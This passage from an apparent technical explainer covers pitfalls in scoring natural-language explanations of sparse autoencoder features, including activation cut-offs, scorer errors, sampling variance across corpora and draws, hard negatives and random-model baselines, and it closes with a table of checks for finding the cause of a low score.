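In some SAEs, the cut-off also depends on the other features. Suppose a top-K SAE keeps the three strongest features on each token, and the "stop" feature has a value of 2.9 on two tokens before the cut-off. On the first token, three other features have values of 5, 4 and 3, so the SAE sets the "stop" feature to zero. On the second, the others have values of 5, 4 and 2, so the "stop" feature stays active. One context may then count as a negative example and the other as a positive one, even though the feature had the same value in both before the cut-off. BatchTopK SAEs, as Korznikov and colleagues describe them, select the strongest activations across a whole batch, so unrelated texts can also affect whether a feature stays active.

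Researchers sometimes add their own cut-offs. Van der Ben and colleagues counted a feature as active in a corpus if its highest activation exceeded 0.1 in Pythia-160M or 100 in Apertus-8B. Apertus needed the much higher cut-off because activations in its SAE reach hundreds or thousands. A cut-off that suits one model may be meaningless in another.

A tester can measure the effect without rerunning the scorer. Suppose a scorer has a recall of 0.8 and accepts 30 of 100 negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. It accepts 24 of the 40 negatives just below the cut-off and 6 of the other 60. Leaving out those 40 lowers the false-positive rate from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises balanced accuracy to 0.85.

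The rise could also come from phrases like "bus stop", which may lie just below the cut-off and which the explanation "the word stop" wrongly accepts. To tell whether the cut-off or the explanation is at fault, somebody has to read the 24 accepted texts and decide whether each one contains the concept.

### Mistakes by the scorer

A scorer can also misapply a good explanation. Given "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", it might accept "I never stop for lunch" because it treats the explanation as a description of negation in general. Van der Ben and colleagues note that earlier work found lower detection scores with smaller scorers. Hard negatives probably make such mistakes more common because they require finer distinctions.

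A person can judge the same contexts to separate the scorer's mistakes from the explanation's. The person sees only the explanation and the text, and decides whether they match. The table shows invented results for 50 hard negatives.

| | Person says it fits | Person says it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer accepts | 5 | 15 |
| Scorer rejects | 2 | 28 |

The scorer's false-positive rate is 20/50, or 0.40, but the person's is 7/50, or 0.14, so most of the false positives are the scorer's errors. Only the seven contexts that the person accepts are evidence of a mismatch between the explanation and the feature. The person should judge the activating contexts too, because a stricter reading could also lower recall.

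A stronger language model can do the same job for more features, though it may make some of the same mistakes as the first scorer. When an explanation states a precise rule, an even simpler check is possible. For example, a program can find every "stop" that follows "don't" or "won't", and a tester can compare the scorer's answers with the program's. This measures how well the scorer applies the rule, regardless of what the feature does.

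People also make mistakes. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study reached only moderate to substantial agreement, with Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.66 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One expert read summaries of the generated explanations before looking at the activating examples, and later changed three labels to "well explained", which the researchers attribute to anchoring on the summaries. A person who checks a scorer should therefore not see its answers first, and a second person should judge the doubtful cases.

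### How much scores vary with the sample

Even with a good scorer, a single test may give a misleading result because of the contexts it includes. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this effect for about 250 features at a time in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They compared four corpora, five random draws of activating contexts, two explainers, three paraphrases of each explanation and three SAE architectures. The corpora were the Pile, the web-text collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code.

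The table gives their results for detection. The first two columns of figures show how much of the variance in scores comes from each of the five factors. The last two give the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features when only one factor changes. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and the team regards values below 0.5 as poor.

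| Factor | Share of variance, Pythia | Share of variance, Apertus | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60% | 46% | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Draw of contexts | 20% | 17% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explainer | 11% | 9% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Paraphrase | 8% | 13% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| SAE architecture | 1% | 15% | not applicable | not applicable |

The four pipeline choices account for 99% of this variance in Pythia and 85% in Apertus. These shares come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives slightly different ones for Apertus, with 50% for the corpus and 11% for the architecture. In both versions the five shares add up to 100%, so they evidently leave out the differences between individual features.

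Part of the corpus effect may be real, since a feature can behave differently in code and in encyclopaedia articles. That cannot explain differences between random draws from the same corpus. Across five draws in Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another little more than expected by chance. Average scores can therefore be stable even when a single feature's score is a poor measure of that feature.

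One Pythia feature received nearly identical explanations in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 while its detection score stayed at 0.65. A score can therefore change even when the quality of the explanation does not.

Averaging over several draws helps. If the ICC for one draw is ρ, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average over k draws:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

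Reaching 0.5 would take five draws in Pythia and 14 in Apertus. Larger tests also reduce sampling error. Van der Ben and colleagues used only ten activating and ten non-activating contexts per feature. At a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, a test of that size has a standard error of about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for 100 contexts of each kind.

The high ICC for paraphrases suggests that the scorer's answers depended little on the exact wording, although the same model wrote the paraphrases and scored them. For fuzzing, however, the ICC for paraphrases was only 0.24 in Pythia and 0.27 in Apertus. This weakens a diagnostic that Kim and colleagues suggest, in which a low fuzzing score and a high detection score are a sign that the explanation describes the general context but misses a pattern in the tokens. Because the fuzzing scores are so unstable, a tester should repeat the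 measurement before drawing that conclusion.

Van der Ben and colleagues used random negatives and scored with Gemini Flash throughout, so their figures do not show how much variance switching to hard negatives would add. The reversed comparisons in Delisle and Tan's experiment suggest it could be large.

### Would hard negatives expose a random model?

Heap and colleagues found that features from a model with random weights often score about as well as features from a trained one, so the scores don't reliably measure what a model has learned. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained model and several randomised copies had similar fuzzing and detection scores. Scores were close to chance only in a control that replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the smallest Pythia models. *SAEBench* (2025), a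 collection of tests for SAEs, likewise reports only slightly higher scores for trained Pythia-1B than for a random version.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised only the SAE. Their partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Even when the encoder weights stayed random and training could change only the thresholds and the decoder, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

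Neither study used hard negatives. Korznikov and colleagues tested each explanation on 50 activating and 50 random non-activating sequences. Heap and colleagues describe their negatives only as examples with zero activation and mention no selection for similarity. It is therefore unknown whether harder negatives would separate trained models from random ones.

There is reason to doubt that they would. A random model still gives each word a consistent representation, so an SAE can learn features for single words. Heap and colleagues measured how concentrated a feature is with the entropy

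H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t,

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, summed over its strongest examples. H is zero for a feature that fires on one token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers. In the random copies it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

In one random copy, a feature fired on the word "small" in all its top examples, but its explanation referred to adjectives of size in general and to nouns described by their size. Hard negatives with "large" or "tiny" would show that this explanation is too broad. The narrower explanation "the word small" is easy to write, though, and might pass any test. A feature that depends on context, such as one that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", is harder to explain precisely. With good explainers, hard negatives could therefore lower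 the trained model's scores more than the random model's. Reporting entropy beside the score would at least show whether a high score comes from single-word features.

Drawing hard negatives from features with similar decoder directions could also favour a random SAE. Korznikov and colleagues tried one version whose 73,728 decoder directions were fixed at uniformly random values in 2,304 dimensions. The cosine similarity between two such directions is typically about 0.02 in absolute value, and even a feature's nearest neighbour has a similarity of only about 0.09. Negatives from these neighbours would be little harder than negatives from unrelated features, while a trained SAE would be tested on negatives from features that really are related. Choosing negatives by text embedding would avoid this.

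### Finding the cause

Repeating the test on new contexts is a sensible first step, because a low score that doesn't recur needs no further explanation. If the score stays low, reading the false positives can help distinguish most of the other causes.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Score the same explanation on new contexts of the same kind | The score changes markedly |
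| Scorer error | Ask a person or stronger model whether each context fits the explanation | They reject many contexts that the scorer accepted |
| Cut-off | Leave out contexts just below it, and read them | The score rises, and the texts contain the concept |
| Absorption or incoherent splitting | List the other features that fire on the false positives | Another feature covers them, and only a list of exceptions describes the boundary |
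| No clear pattern in the feature | Have several people read its activating contexts without the explanation | They find no common pattern |
| Explanation too broad | Look for a general rule that excludes the false positives, and test it on new contexts | The rule predicts where the feature fires |
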